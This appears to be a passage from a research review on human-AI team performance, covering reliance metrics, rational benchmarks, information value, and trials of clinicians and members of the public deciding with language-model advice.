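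Many earlier studies measured only how often people followed correct and incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this doesn't distinguish people who already had the same answer as the AI from those who switched to its answer after seeing it. Ten of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use the newer measures.

As with over-reliance and under-reliance, how each outcome counts towards the effect depends on which member is better over the whole task.

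| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | If the AI is the better member | If the person is the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0 | +1 inherent |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −1 collaborative | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1 inherent | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 collaborative |

The share of the inherent potential that the team realises therefore equals relative self-reliance if the AI is the better of the two, and relative AI reliance if the person is.

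In the image experiment, the AI was the better member, so relative self-reliance was 58% with the baseline AI and 89% with the complementary one. Relative AI reliance with the complementary AI was between about 57% and 64%, assuming nobody ended up wrong on an image that both they and the AI had right. This supports Hemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people tended to rely on this AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong, although they were much better at keeping their right answers than at giving up their wrong ones.

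People showed the same tendency in a much larger body of data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these. In another 13% of cases, the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their answer in 80% of these.

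Out of 100 cases, these rates give the following results:

| Compared with | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 10.4 | 13.9 | −3.5 |
| The person alone | 7.1 | 2.6 | +4.5 |

The team therefore beats the person but not the AI. To match the AI, people would have had to accept its correct answers in about half of these disagreements instead of a third, without accepting more of its wrong ones.

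The result also depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If people kept the same habits on another task, the team would beat the person if the AI was right in more than about 37% of disagreements, and would beat the AI if it was right in less than about 55%. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. The same people could therefore achieve complementary team performance with a less accurate AI, although they would not necessarily make fewer errors overall.

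Schemmer and colleagues use these measures to express the condition that right overrides must outnumber wrong ones, which they treat as the test for complementary team performance. RAIR is relative AI reliance, RSR is relative self-reliance, and CA and IA are the numbers of instances where only the AI and only the person was right. If the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, the condition is:

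RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

This tests only whether the team beats the AI. If the person is the better member, right switches to the AI's answer must instead outnumber wrong ones:

RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 online participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be wrong on half of them, which made the person more accurate than the AI.

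| | AI's answer only | AI's answer with influential words highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The group without highlighting did better than the AI's 50% but not than its own first answers. This would therefore count as complementary team performance under the published formula, but correctly would not under the second condition. Highlighting significantly increased relative AI reliance but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. Even so, Schemmer and colleagues report that the teams did not do significantly better than people alone.

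At its normal accuracy, the AI would have been far better than the participants. Rejecting 70% of its useful corrections would then have been a large loss compared with using the AI alone, whereas in the experiment it was only a missed gain. A reliance rate measured on one mix of cases is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to use a team on another mix.

Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer, so they miss any gain from correcting an answer that both got wrong and any loss from changing an answer that both got right.

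### Few instances and mostly online workers

The two experiments by Hemmer and colleagues had enough participants to detect differences between groups, but each used only 15 instances. With 15 images, one image changes the AI's error rate by almost seven percentage points. The significance tests treat the AI's error on those instances as fixed, so they show whether the result would probably hold for other participants, not for other images or houses.

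The researchers also removed 19 of the 120 people recruited for the house-price experiment, for entering prices above the stated maximum or as statistical outliers. Removing them is reasonable in an online study, where some people don't try, but it may make the teams look better than they would in practice, because an organisation can't discard employees' worst estimates after acting on them.

The participants were people recruited online, not estate agents. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were also lay people or crowdworkers, and seven of the papers used a simulated AI. Professionals may know more about the task, have more to lose from a mistake, and be more confident in their first answer.

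*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a much smaller gain than the image experiment. More than 200 dermatologists each classified 24 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. It rose by 3 points on cases with correct advice and fell by 7 points on cases with incorrect advice. At those rates, the advice raises overall accuracy only if it is correct more than about 70% of the time.

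### Whether the person should answer first

Asking people for a first answer may change their final one. It makes them think about the case before the AI can influence them, which could reduce over-reliance, but it also gives them an answer to defend. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, but leaves open whether this would prevent harmful reliance or reinforce the accountant's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues suggest the first answer may explain why their participants so rarely changed their answers.

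People seem less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual reasoning puzzles in several stages. When they disagreed with the AI, the odds that they would adopt its answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether each answer was correct. The study does not show whether answering first made people more confident, because everyone in the analysis had done so.

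The wording of the final step may matter too. In their image experiment, Hemmer and colleagues asked people to adjust the AI's answer, while in their hotel experiment, Schemmer and colleagues let people change their own. People accepted correct advice more often in the image experiment, but the tasks also differed, so we can't tell whether the wording was responsible.

The first answers may not match what people would do without any AI. By the tenth image, a participant has seen nine AI answers and may have learned from them. Someone who knows that help is coming may also try less hard on the first answer, in which case the experiment overstates the gain over a person who works alone.

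Testing the effect of order requires a group that sees the AI's answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. Physicians in the other group first worked on each case with conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and then revised or kept those answers.

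Physicians who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%, so both arrangements helped. The 95% interval for the difference between 82% and 85% runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's answer first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16, but this is weaker evidence because it was a secondary outcome. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

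The physician's first answer may also have influenced the AI in this trial. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep the two separate. If an AI repeats a physician's mistake, the mistake looks confirmed. Sending the AI only the case, and comparing the answers afterwards, would prevent the physician's answer from influencing it.

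A hospital that shows physicians the AI's answer before they decide would still need their unaided answers on a random sample of cases to find out how often the AI leads them away from correct diagnoses.

Another option is to keep the first answers independent and ask no one to reconsider. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which an answer stands if the person and the AI agree, and otherwise a second person is asked without seeing either answer. They simulated it by combining recorded answers from people who had worked without the AI. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and the difference in the pooled data was 4.45 percentage points.

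When the AI was correct, the second person agreed with it in 71% of disagreements, while advised people switched to its answer in 34%. The advised people had already got the case wrong, whereas the second person was new to it and might have found it easy, so this gap does not measure how stubborn people become after answering. When the AI was incorrect, the second person rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for advised people. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

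The extra accuracy requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Where people with the AI's advice did worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap. An organisation that is legally allowed to automate the decision should therefore also compare the rule with the AI alone before paying for a second person.

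## Reanalyses against the best possible use of both opinions

The complementarity potential compares the better member with perfect hindsight, so it can be high even when the two can't be expected to do better together. Suppose a person and an AI predict the tosses of a fair coin. The person always says heads and the AI always says tails. Each is wrong half the time, so the potential is 0.5. On every toss, one of the two is right, so picking the right answer each time would remove every error, and all of this potential is inherent. But nobody can know before the toss which answer to pick, so no way of combining the two can be expected to beat 50% accuracy.

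Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to online participants and to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 77.8%. The best rule for using the participants' answer when the AI was unsure scored 69.3%. Even when Xu and colleagues used the test answers to choose the confidence threshold, they reached only 69.5%.

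The AI's confidence was a poor guide to whose answer to use because it averaged 65% on the questions that only the participants got right, higher than the 52% on questions that both got wrong. Other clues might work better. In the set of questions about spotting sabotage by AI agents, picking the better answer every time would have added 21.9 points, but the confidence rule added none.

### The baseline and the rational benchmark

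Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose an upper limit on joint performance that depends only on what someone could know when deciding. The limit is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer, and then picks one of the two answers. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right on cases that look the same, but not the outcome of the current case.

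Guo and colleagues use scores, such as accuracy, so higher is better. Let S_H and S_AI be the scores of the person's and the AI's answers on an instance, and let v be everything visible before the decision, including both answers. Then:

baseline = max(average S_H, average S_AI)

benchmark = average over v of max(expected S_H given v, expected S_AI given v)

The baseline is the better member's average score. The rational benchmark is the best expected score when the choice can differ for each v. The difference between them, Δ, is the most that choosing this way could be expected to gain over the better member. In the coin example, nothing visible helps to predict the toss, so both scores are 50% and Δ is zero.

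The reliance level is how often the final decision matches the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree. Guo and colleagues call the ideal decision-maker's reliance level appropriate. A person whose level is higher over-relies on the AI, and one whose level is lower under-relies on it.

The distance between a person's reliance on the AI and the appropriate level doesn't measure how much harm their habits do. With the coin, every reliance level has the same expected score, so following the AI 90% of the time doesn't lower it. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the harm in points of score.

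### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

A person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong instances. To separate these two causes, Guo and colleagues calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the person did. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and discrimination loss is this score minus the person's actual score.

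Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether there is a tumour on each of 100 scans, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 sharp scans and 20 of the 50 blurred ones, and nothing else visible helps predict who is right. The radiologist follows the AI on 40 scans of each kind, with no sign of which ones it got wrong.

| Way of choosing | Times it follows the AI | Right answers |
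|---|---|---|
| Perfect hindsight | 65 | 100 |
| Rational benchmark | 50 | 75 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 80 times | 80 | 69 |
| AI alone (baseline) | 100 | 65 |
| Radiologist with AI | 80 | 59 |

In the benchmark, the decision-maker follows the AI on every sharp scan and the radiologist on every blurred one, and gets 45 + 30 = 75 answers right. An ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 80 times also has to accept its answer on 30 blurred scans, and gets 69 right. The reliance loss is therefore 6 answers, and the discrimination loss is 10. The inherent potential is 35 answers, but only 10 of them are attainable with the visible information.

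Guo and colleagues report both losses as shares of Δ. Here Δ is 10, so the shares are 60% and 100%. They add up to more than 100% because the radiologist did worse than the AI alone. The shares can also look alarming when Δ is tiny, even if the person loses very few points.

The radiologist follows the AI more often than the benchmark does, but advising them to follow it less could lead to fewer right answers. If the radiologist followed it on 25 scans of each kind, still ignoring sharpness, the reliance loss would disappear, but right answers would fall from 59 to about 50. The radiologist would gain the full 6 answers from correcting the reliance level only if they already knew on which scans to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

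### How the same team can seem to trust the AI too much and too little

Researchers usually define over-reliance and under-reliance by whether the AI's answer was right, as Raees and Papangelis still do in their 2026 review. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. When a team beats the person but not the AI, researchers infer that people relied on the AI too little. But when they count the errors in the same experiment, they often find that most came from accepting wrong AI answers, which suggests that people relied on it too much.

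The radiologist would have got six more scans right by following the AI every time, which suggests under-reliance. But the radiologist accepted 28 wrong AI answers and rejected only 13 right ones, which suggests over-reliance. Following the AI only on the sharp scans would have got 16 more scans right.

Counting reliance mistakes in hindsight also penalises good decisions. The ideal decision-maker accepts 5 wrong AI answers on the sharp scans and rejects 20 right ones on the blurred scans. The usual definition counts all 25 as mistakes, although nobody could have done better with the information available. Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance rates have the same drawback.

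### Three published experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from 2019 to 2021. In all three, they used the AI alone as the baseline because it performed better than the humans alone. Since the AI systems are from that period, the results are more useful for showing how the benchmark changes the interpretation of an experiment than for predicting how people would do with current AI.

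In Lai and Tan's (2019) experiment, the first to be reanalyzed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The reanalysis covered five groups that saw the AI's answer, some with extra information such as highlighted words or the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan had concluded that people trusted the AI more and decided better when it gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone did better than almost every group. An ideal decision-maker who relied on the AI as often as the participants did would also mostly have done worse than the AI. This can only be because some participants followed the AI too rarely, since an ideal decision-maker who follows it too often still does at least as well as the AI alone.

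The benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, so even ideal use of the participants' answers would have gained little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words did. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps seeing it led people to keep their own answer only when they felt sure.

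The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but adding explanations from the AI did not significantly improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that participants relied too much on the AI, because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

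The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than the benchmark did, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, and they achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the AI alone. They therefore needed help recognising which of the AI's answers were likely to be wrong, rather than less trust in the AI overall.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others answered before seeing it and then revised their answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the prediction immediately, so the same accuracy was a worse result for that group. People who answered first had a smaller reliance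 loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

This last result is less secure than the others. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate of the benchmark and report that all their conclusions held. But in their description of the repeat, the group that saw the AI's prediction immediately did better on reliance loss, which is the opposite of their main result.

They also conclude that people were better at estimating the probability of re-arrest than at answering yes or no, partly because the probability scores were higher. But the scores aren't comparable in this way. The score was 1 minus the squared error, so someone who knew nothing would get 0.75 by always saying 50%, but would average 0.5 by guessing yes or no at random.

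### The value of the information each party holds

The rational benchmark allows only one of the two original answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, remove this restriction, so their ideal decision-maker can give any answer. R is the best average score attainable with a given set of information. The value of an AI's predictions to someone who already has the person's decisions is:

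R(person's decisions and AI's predictions) − R(person's decisions)

To estimate the value the AI adds to the person's decisions, the researchers train one statistical model to predict outcomes from those decisions alone and another to predict them from both the decisions and the AI's output. They then choose the best action under each model and compare the scores. Swapping the person and the AI in this calculation gives the value the person adds to the AI.

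Two sources can be useless separately and perfect together. Guo and colleagues describe an example of this kind, which could look like this, with four equally common cases:

| Person's answer | AI's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

If the correct answer is yes exactly when the two members disagree, each member is right half the time. An ideal decision-maker who must pick one of their answers is right in three cases out of four, because both members are wrong in the fourth. Someone free to give any answer can always be right by answering yes when the members disagree and no when they agree. Amin and colleagues likewise argue that an AI's usefulness as an assistant depends on the joint value of its information and the person's, which tests of the AI alone don't measure.

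Information value also differs from accuracy. Someone who got every yes-or-no question wrong would have the highest possible information value, because an ideal decision-maker would reverse every answer.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from 2022 in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The available information consisted of these judgements, the AI's predictions and seven hand-labelled features of the videos, such as whether a face flickered, so it didn't include everything a viewer could notice. The AI's predictions held about 65% of this information and people's first judgements about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements still held only about 30%.

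On chest X-rays, each of five AI models added at least 20% of the available information to what radiologists' reports held, and the reports added information to every model. But software had reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain, which probably made the radiologists' contribution look smaller than it was. The researchers tested different ways of weighing missed cases against false alarms, and one model was the most informative under all of them, so a hospital could choose it without first agreeing on the weights.

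Extra information from an AI doesn't guarantee a better team. In an experiment with 421 people, Guo and colleagues compared two AIs that predicted house prices with about the same accuracy. One used two features that the researchers had disguised from participants, so its predictions could give people more new information. Each person estimated 12 prices alone and then revised those estimates with an AI's help.

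| Reduction in average error, in percentage points | AI with more new information | AI with less new information |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Standard explanation | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Standard explanation with new information highlighted | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All groups | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI with more new information helped people more, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. This AI had a clear advantage only when the explanation highlighted the features that gave it information people lacked. Guo and colleagues compare against people's unaided estimates, so they measure only augmentation.

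They also compared four tasks from an earlier dataset and concluded that the amount of information an AI adds predicts how much it helps people. The four tasks fit this pattern only loosely. The AI added the least information on a task about cities, yet the gain there was two and a half times as large as on a task about census data.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use information value to study explanations. An explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, so it can only help people who haven't fully used that information. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review data, people without explanations had captured only about a fifth of the available value, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. But highlighting words at random also raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may not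 have come from the explanations' content.

In another task, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little information that people's own decisions lacked, and accuracy changed by −2 to +1 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people miss.

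### When the calculated ceiling is wrong

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often each member is right for every combination of visible facts and answers. With few instances, the estimate can be far too high. Suppose they have records of 20 tosses of a fair coin, each with its time. If they treat each time as a separate kind of case, each kind has only one record, so they can choose the answer that matches it and the calculated benchmark is 100%. Even if they group the tosses into ten pairs and choose the better answer for each pair, they will get 75% on average. Testing those choices on new tosses would give an estimate of about 50%.

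In 2024, Guo and colleagues used the first kind of calculation for their main results, as an upper bound, so those results may exaggerate how much better the LSAT teams could have done. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem if they all answer the same few questions, because each question still has only one correct answer. For the cautious version, Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases and tested the groupings on separate data.

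The records may also lack something the person noticed, such as how a patient looked. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest using the person's unaided decision as a stand-in for this private information, which is another reason to collect unaided decisions. A clinician may be unable to reach even an accurate benchmark when using a new AI of unknown accuracy, which is the situation Byun and Wilder model.

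Restricting the benchmark to two answers can also make it too low, because this excludes averages and other answers that neither member proposed. Guo and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method may not suit numerical answers, but applied it to the probabilities of re-arrest.

If the person gives a fair coin a 100% chance of landing heads and the AI gives it 0%, picking either answer earns an average score of 0.5 under the scoring rule in the re-arrest experiment, while answering 50% earns 0.75. A team could therefore beat the supposed ceiling by averaging the two answers.

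### Choosing a ceiling

An organisation can rule out delegation if the inherent potential is small. If it is large, the organisation still needs to find out whether any information available beforehand predicts whether the human or the AI will be right.

The rational benchmark suits an organisation whose staff already choose between their own answer and an AI's. If the benchmark is barely above the AI alone, as in the hotel-review experiment, training staff to choose better can't make the team much better than the AI. If it is well above the team's score and most of the shortfall is discrimination loss, as with the LSAT questions, the organisation should look for signs of when the AI is wrong and show them to staff. A large reliance loss is a reason to try a different rule for when staff may override the AI. The rule needs testing because changing how often staff override the AI could also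 change which answers they override.

For numerical answers such as house prices and risk estimates, the information-value method gives a more suitable ceiling because it allows averages and entirely new answers. It can also help an organisation choose between AI models before staff use them, as in the X-ray analysis. The house-price experiment suggests also testing the chosen model with staff, because they may not use the extra information.

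## Experiments with separate groups for each arrangement

Researchers can keep a person's first answer from influencing a second by assigning different people to each arrangement. One group works alone, another works with the AI, and the researchers score the AI by itself on the same cases. If they assign people at random, the groups are alike on average, so the difference between their results measures the effect of the arrangement.

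The design also suits long tasks. In Baek and colleagues' stock-ordering game, each order changes how much stock the player has later, so a player can't make each decision first alone and then again with advice.

Comparing the solo group's answers with the AI's on each case gives the inherent potential. But the design can't show how much of the total effect is inherent, because the people who decide with the AI never answer the same cases alone.

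### Three ways to order stock

Baek and colleagues ran their game with 69 people in a classroom. Players ordered a product over many periods without knowing future demand. They earned money on each sale and paid to store leftover stock. Each player's score was their profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no leftover stock, so a score of 1 was unattainable in practice.

Each player had three products and was randomly assigned a different arrangement for each. Each product therefore had a separate group of players for each arrangement. Some players didn't finish, which left 187 games.

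| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person decides, seeing a standard formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person decides, seeing the formula's and a language model's recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person can give guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model alone, seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |

People advised by the language model scored 0.5338, and the better of the human and AI comparisons scored 0.4842, so the effect was 0.0496, a gain of about 10%. (The 0.4842 is slightly above the language model's own average, apparently because Baek and colleagues picked the better comparison separately for each product.)

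Letting the model decide under human guidance scored about 0.07 lower than letting the person decide with its advice. It also scored slightly lower than the model without any guidance, although Baek and colleagues don't test that difference. They caution that a stronger model, or a better way of turning guidance into orders, could narrow or reverse the gap between guidance and advice.

The "human alone" players in this calculation saw the formula's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this comparison because many companies already work this way. Such a company can use it to decide whether to add a language model, but it doesn't measure how people would do without a recommendation. If people would do worse without one, the group effect would hardly change, because the language model already did better than the "human alone" players on average.

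Players improved on the model's orders partly by noticing problems it had missed. For one product, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The model sometimes repeated this mistake, and players ordered more than it recommended. Newer models may need less help with this, so the gain could shrink.

### Gains for the group and for each person

When people work with an AI, their average score can beat both the AI's score and their average alone, even if no individual beats the better of their own score and the AI's. This can happen when weaker people copy the AI and stronger people ignore it. Suppose two people score 40 and 80 alone and the AI scores 60. With the AI they score 60 and 80, which raises their average from 60 to 70, but the first person only matches the AI and the second does no better than alone.

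The individual effect is a person's score with the AI minus the score of that better option. Nobody in the experiment played the same product twice, so Baek and colleagues couldn't calculate it for any player. They could still estimate its average and prove a lower limit on the share of people for whom it is positive.

The limit works as follows. Suppose 70% of people have a better option worth 60 or less, and only 40% of people score 60 or less when they work with the AI. At least 30% of people must then have had a better option of 60 or less and scored above 60 with the AI. The same subtraction works at any score t, so researchers can use whichever t gives the largest result:

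share of people who gain ≥ largest value of [share with better option ≤ t] − [share scoring ≤ t with the AI]

In the example with two people, both shares are the same at every score, so the limit is zero.

| Product | Average individual effect (95% interval) | Least share of players who gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| 2 | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
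| 3 | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The average individual effect is clearly positive for only one product. Across all three it is about 0.019, less than half of the group effect of 0.0496. Much of the group's gain may therefore have come from weaker players copying the model and stronger ones relying on their own judgement. The individual effect slightly understates the teams' performance, because a lucky solo game raises the score a team has to beat, while an unlucky one can't lower it below the model's score.

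Baek and colleagues conclude that at least 30% to 60% of people truly gain, depending on the product. The lower figures are less certain than they look, because each product had only about 21 players per arrangement and the largest gap between two small samples tends to exceed the true gap. If two groups of 21 came from the same population and no two players had the same score, the largest gap would still average about 17 percentage points. The bias is probably smaller here, because many players share the model's score as their better option. But the estimate can't be negative, so the fact that all three intervals exclude zero is weak evidence of a gain. The 60.5% for the first product, however, is hard to explain as chance.

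An average effect of zero can also hide individual gains and losses. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 meeting report, describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar warned that giving every radiologist the AI could help some and harm others. A hospital could offer the AI only to the radiologists it helps, but would have to test each one on many cases to tell a real gain from luck.

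### Clinicians using language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report an early trial of this kind, which they ran in late 2023. They gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

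The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined.

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might do better with training in prompting, or with prompts built into the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the explanations for the shortfall.

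Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response, and used the same cases and scoring. They removed most of the need for prompting skill. Physicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own analysis and then, for physicians who had answered first, set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians with this system scored only 2 to 5 points below the AI alone. (These gaps use the 87% that the trial's results give for the AI alone, while the abstract gives 90%.)

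The shortfall was therefore much smaller than in the earlier trial, which fits the idea that many physicians had not got the best out of GPT-4 by themselves. But the trials took place a year apart, with different physicians and possibly different versions of the model, which could also explain the change. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to an ordinary chatbot or the structured system.

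People assisted by a newer model can still do worse than the model alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians, mostly in France, on difficult kidney cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. The 44 clinicians without AI were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the 53 with suggestions from GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

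| Trial | Without the AI | With the AI | AI alone | With minus without | With minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's answer first | 75% | 85% | 87% | +10 | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, physician's answer first | 75% | 82% | 87% | +7 | −5 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | +20 | −20 |

The kidney trial has both the largest gain over unaided clinicians and the largest shortfall against the AI. Bentegeac and colleagues say the gain was large partly because the cases were difficult and partly because the comparison group had no other reference sources. A physician who can already look things up has less to gain from an AI.

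Prompting can't explain this shortfall, because every clinician in the AI group saw a suggestion prepared in advance. They also answered before seeing it, so their revisions show what went wrong. Of the 178 answers where the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, clinicians corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion may be higher than one in 69. The clinicians would have done better by accepting GPT-5's suggestions more often.

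The same trial allows a rare check on whether people's first answers match those they would give without any AI. Before they saw a suggestion, clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, 12 percentage points less often than the separate group without AI. If they tried less hard because they knew help was coming, their improvement from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates the benefit of the AI. But they also had less experience, a median of 10 years against 15. If they were less skilled, the comparison between groups understates the benefit.

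Everett and colleagues had no separate group without AI, so their 75% comes from first answers and could have the same problem. But physicians without AI in the earlier trial scored almost the same on the same cases, which suggests the problem was small in their study.

### Advice that a clinician would have followed anyway

A separate group can also show how much of the agreement with wrong advice comes from seeing that advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and generated suggestions, but it displayed the suggestions in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

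When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. Counting every agreement with a wrong suggestion as over-reliance would therefore greatly overstate the AI's influence. The 17-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

When doctors saw the AI's suggestions, their top three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without the suggestions. This gain is hard to apply to ordinary practice because the researchers chose unusually difficult cases and the doctors without AI could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the system.

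In this set-up, the doctor chose the questions and the AI heard only the conversation, so its suggestions depended partly on the doctor's skill. Scoring "the AI alone" would require another way to question the patient.

### Members of the public using chatbots

This problem is more serious when patients use a chatbot at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having medical problems described to them. They had to name conditions that might explain each problem and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

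People using the models did worse than both the models alone and the group without a model. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model.

The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. Each group with a model was right less than 44.2% of the time, and none differed significantly from the group without a model.

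The conversations show that the right answer got lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores on the full descriptions. One reason is that people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. Models also misread messages. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

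Participants then chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

The models in this trial date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher score on complete cases would be poor evidence that they do. Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did when using the models. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

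*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between complete test cases and what patients tell a chatbot. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice.

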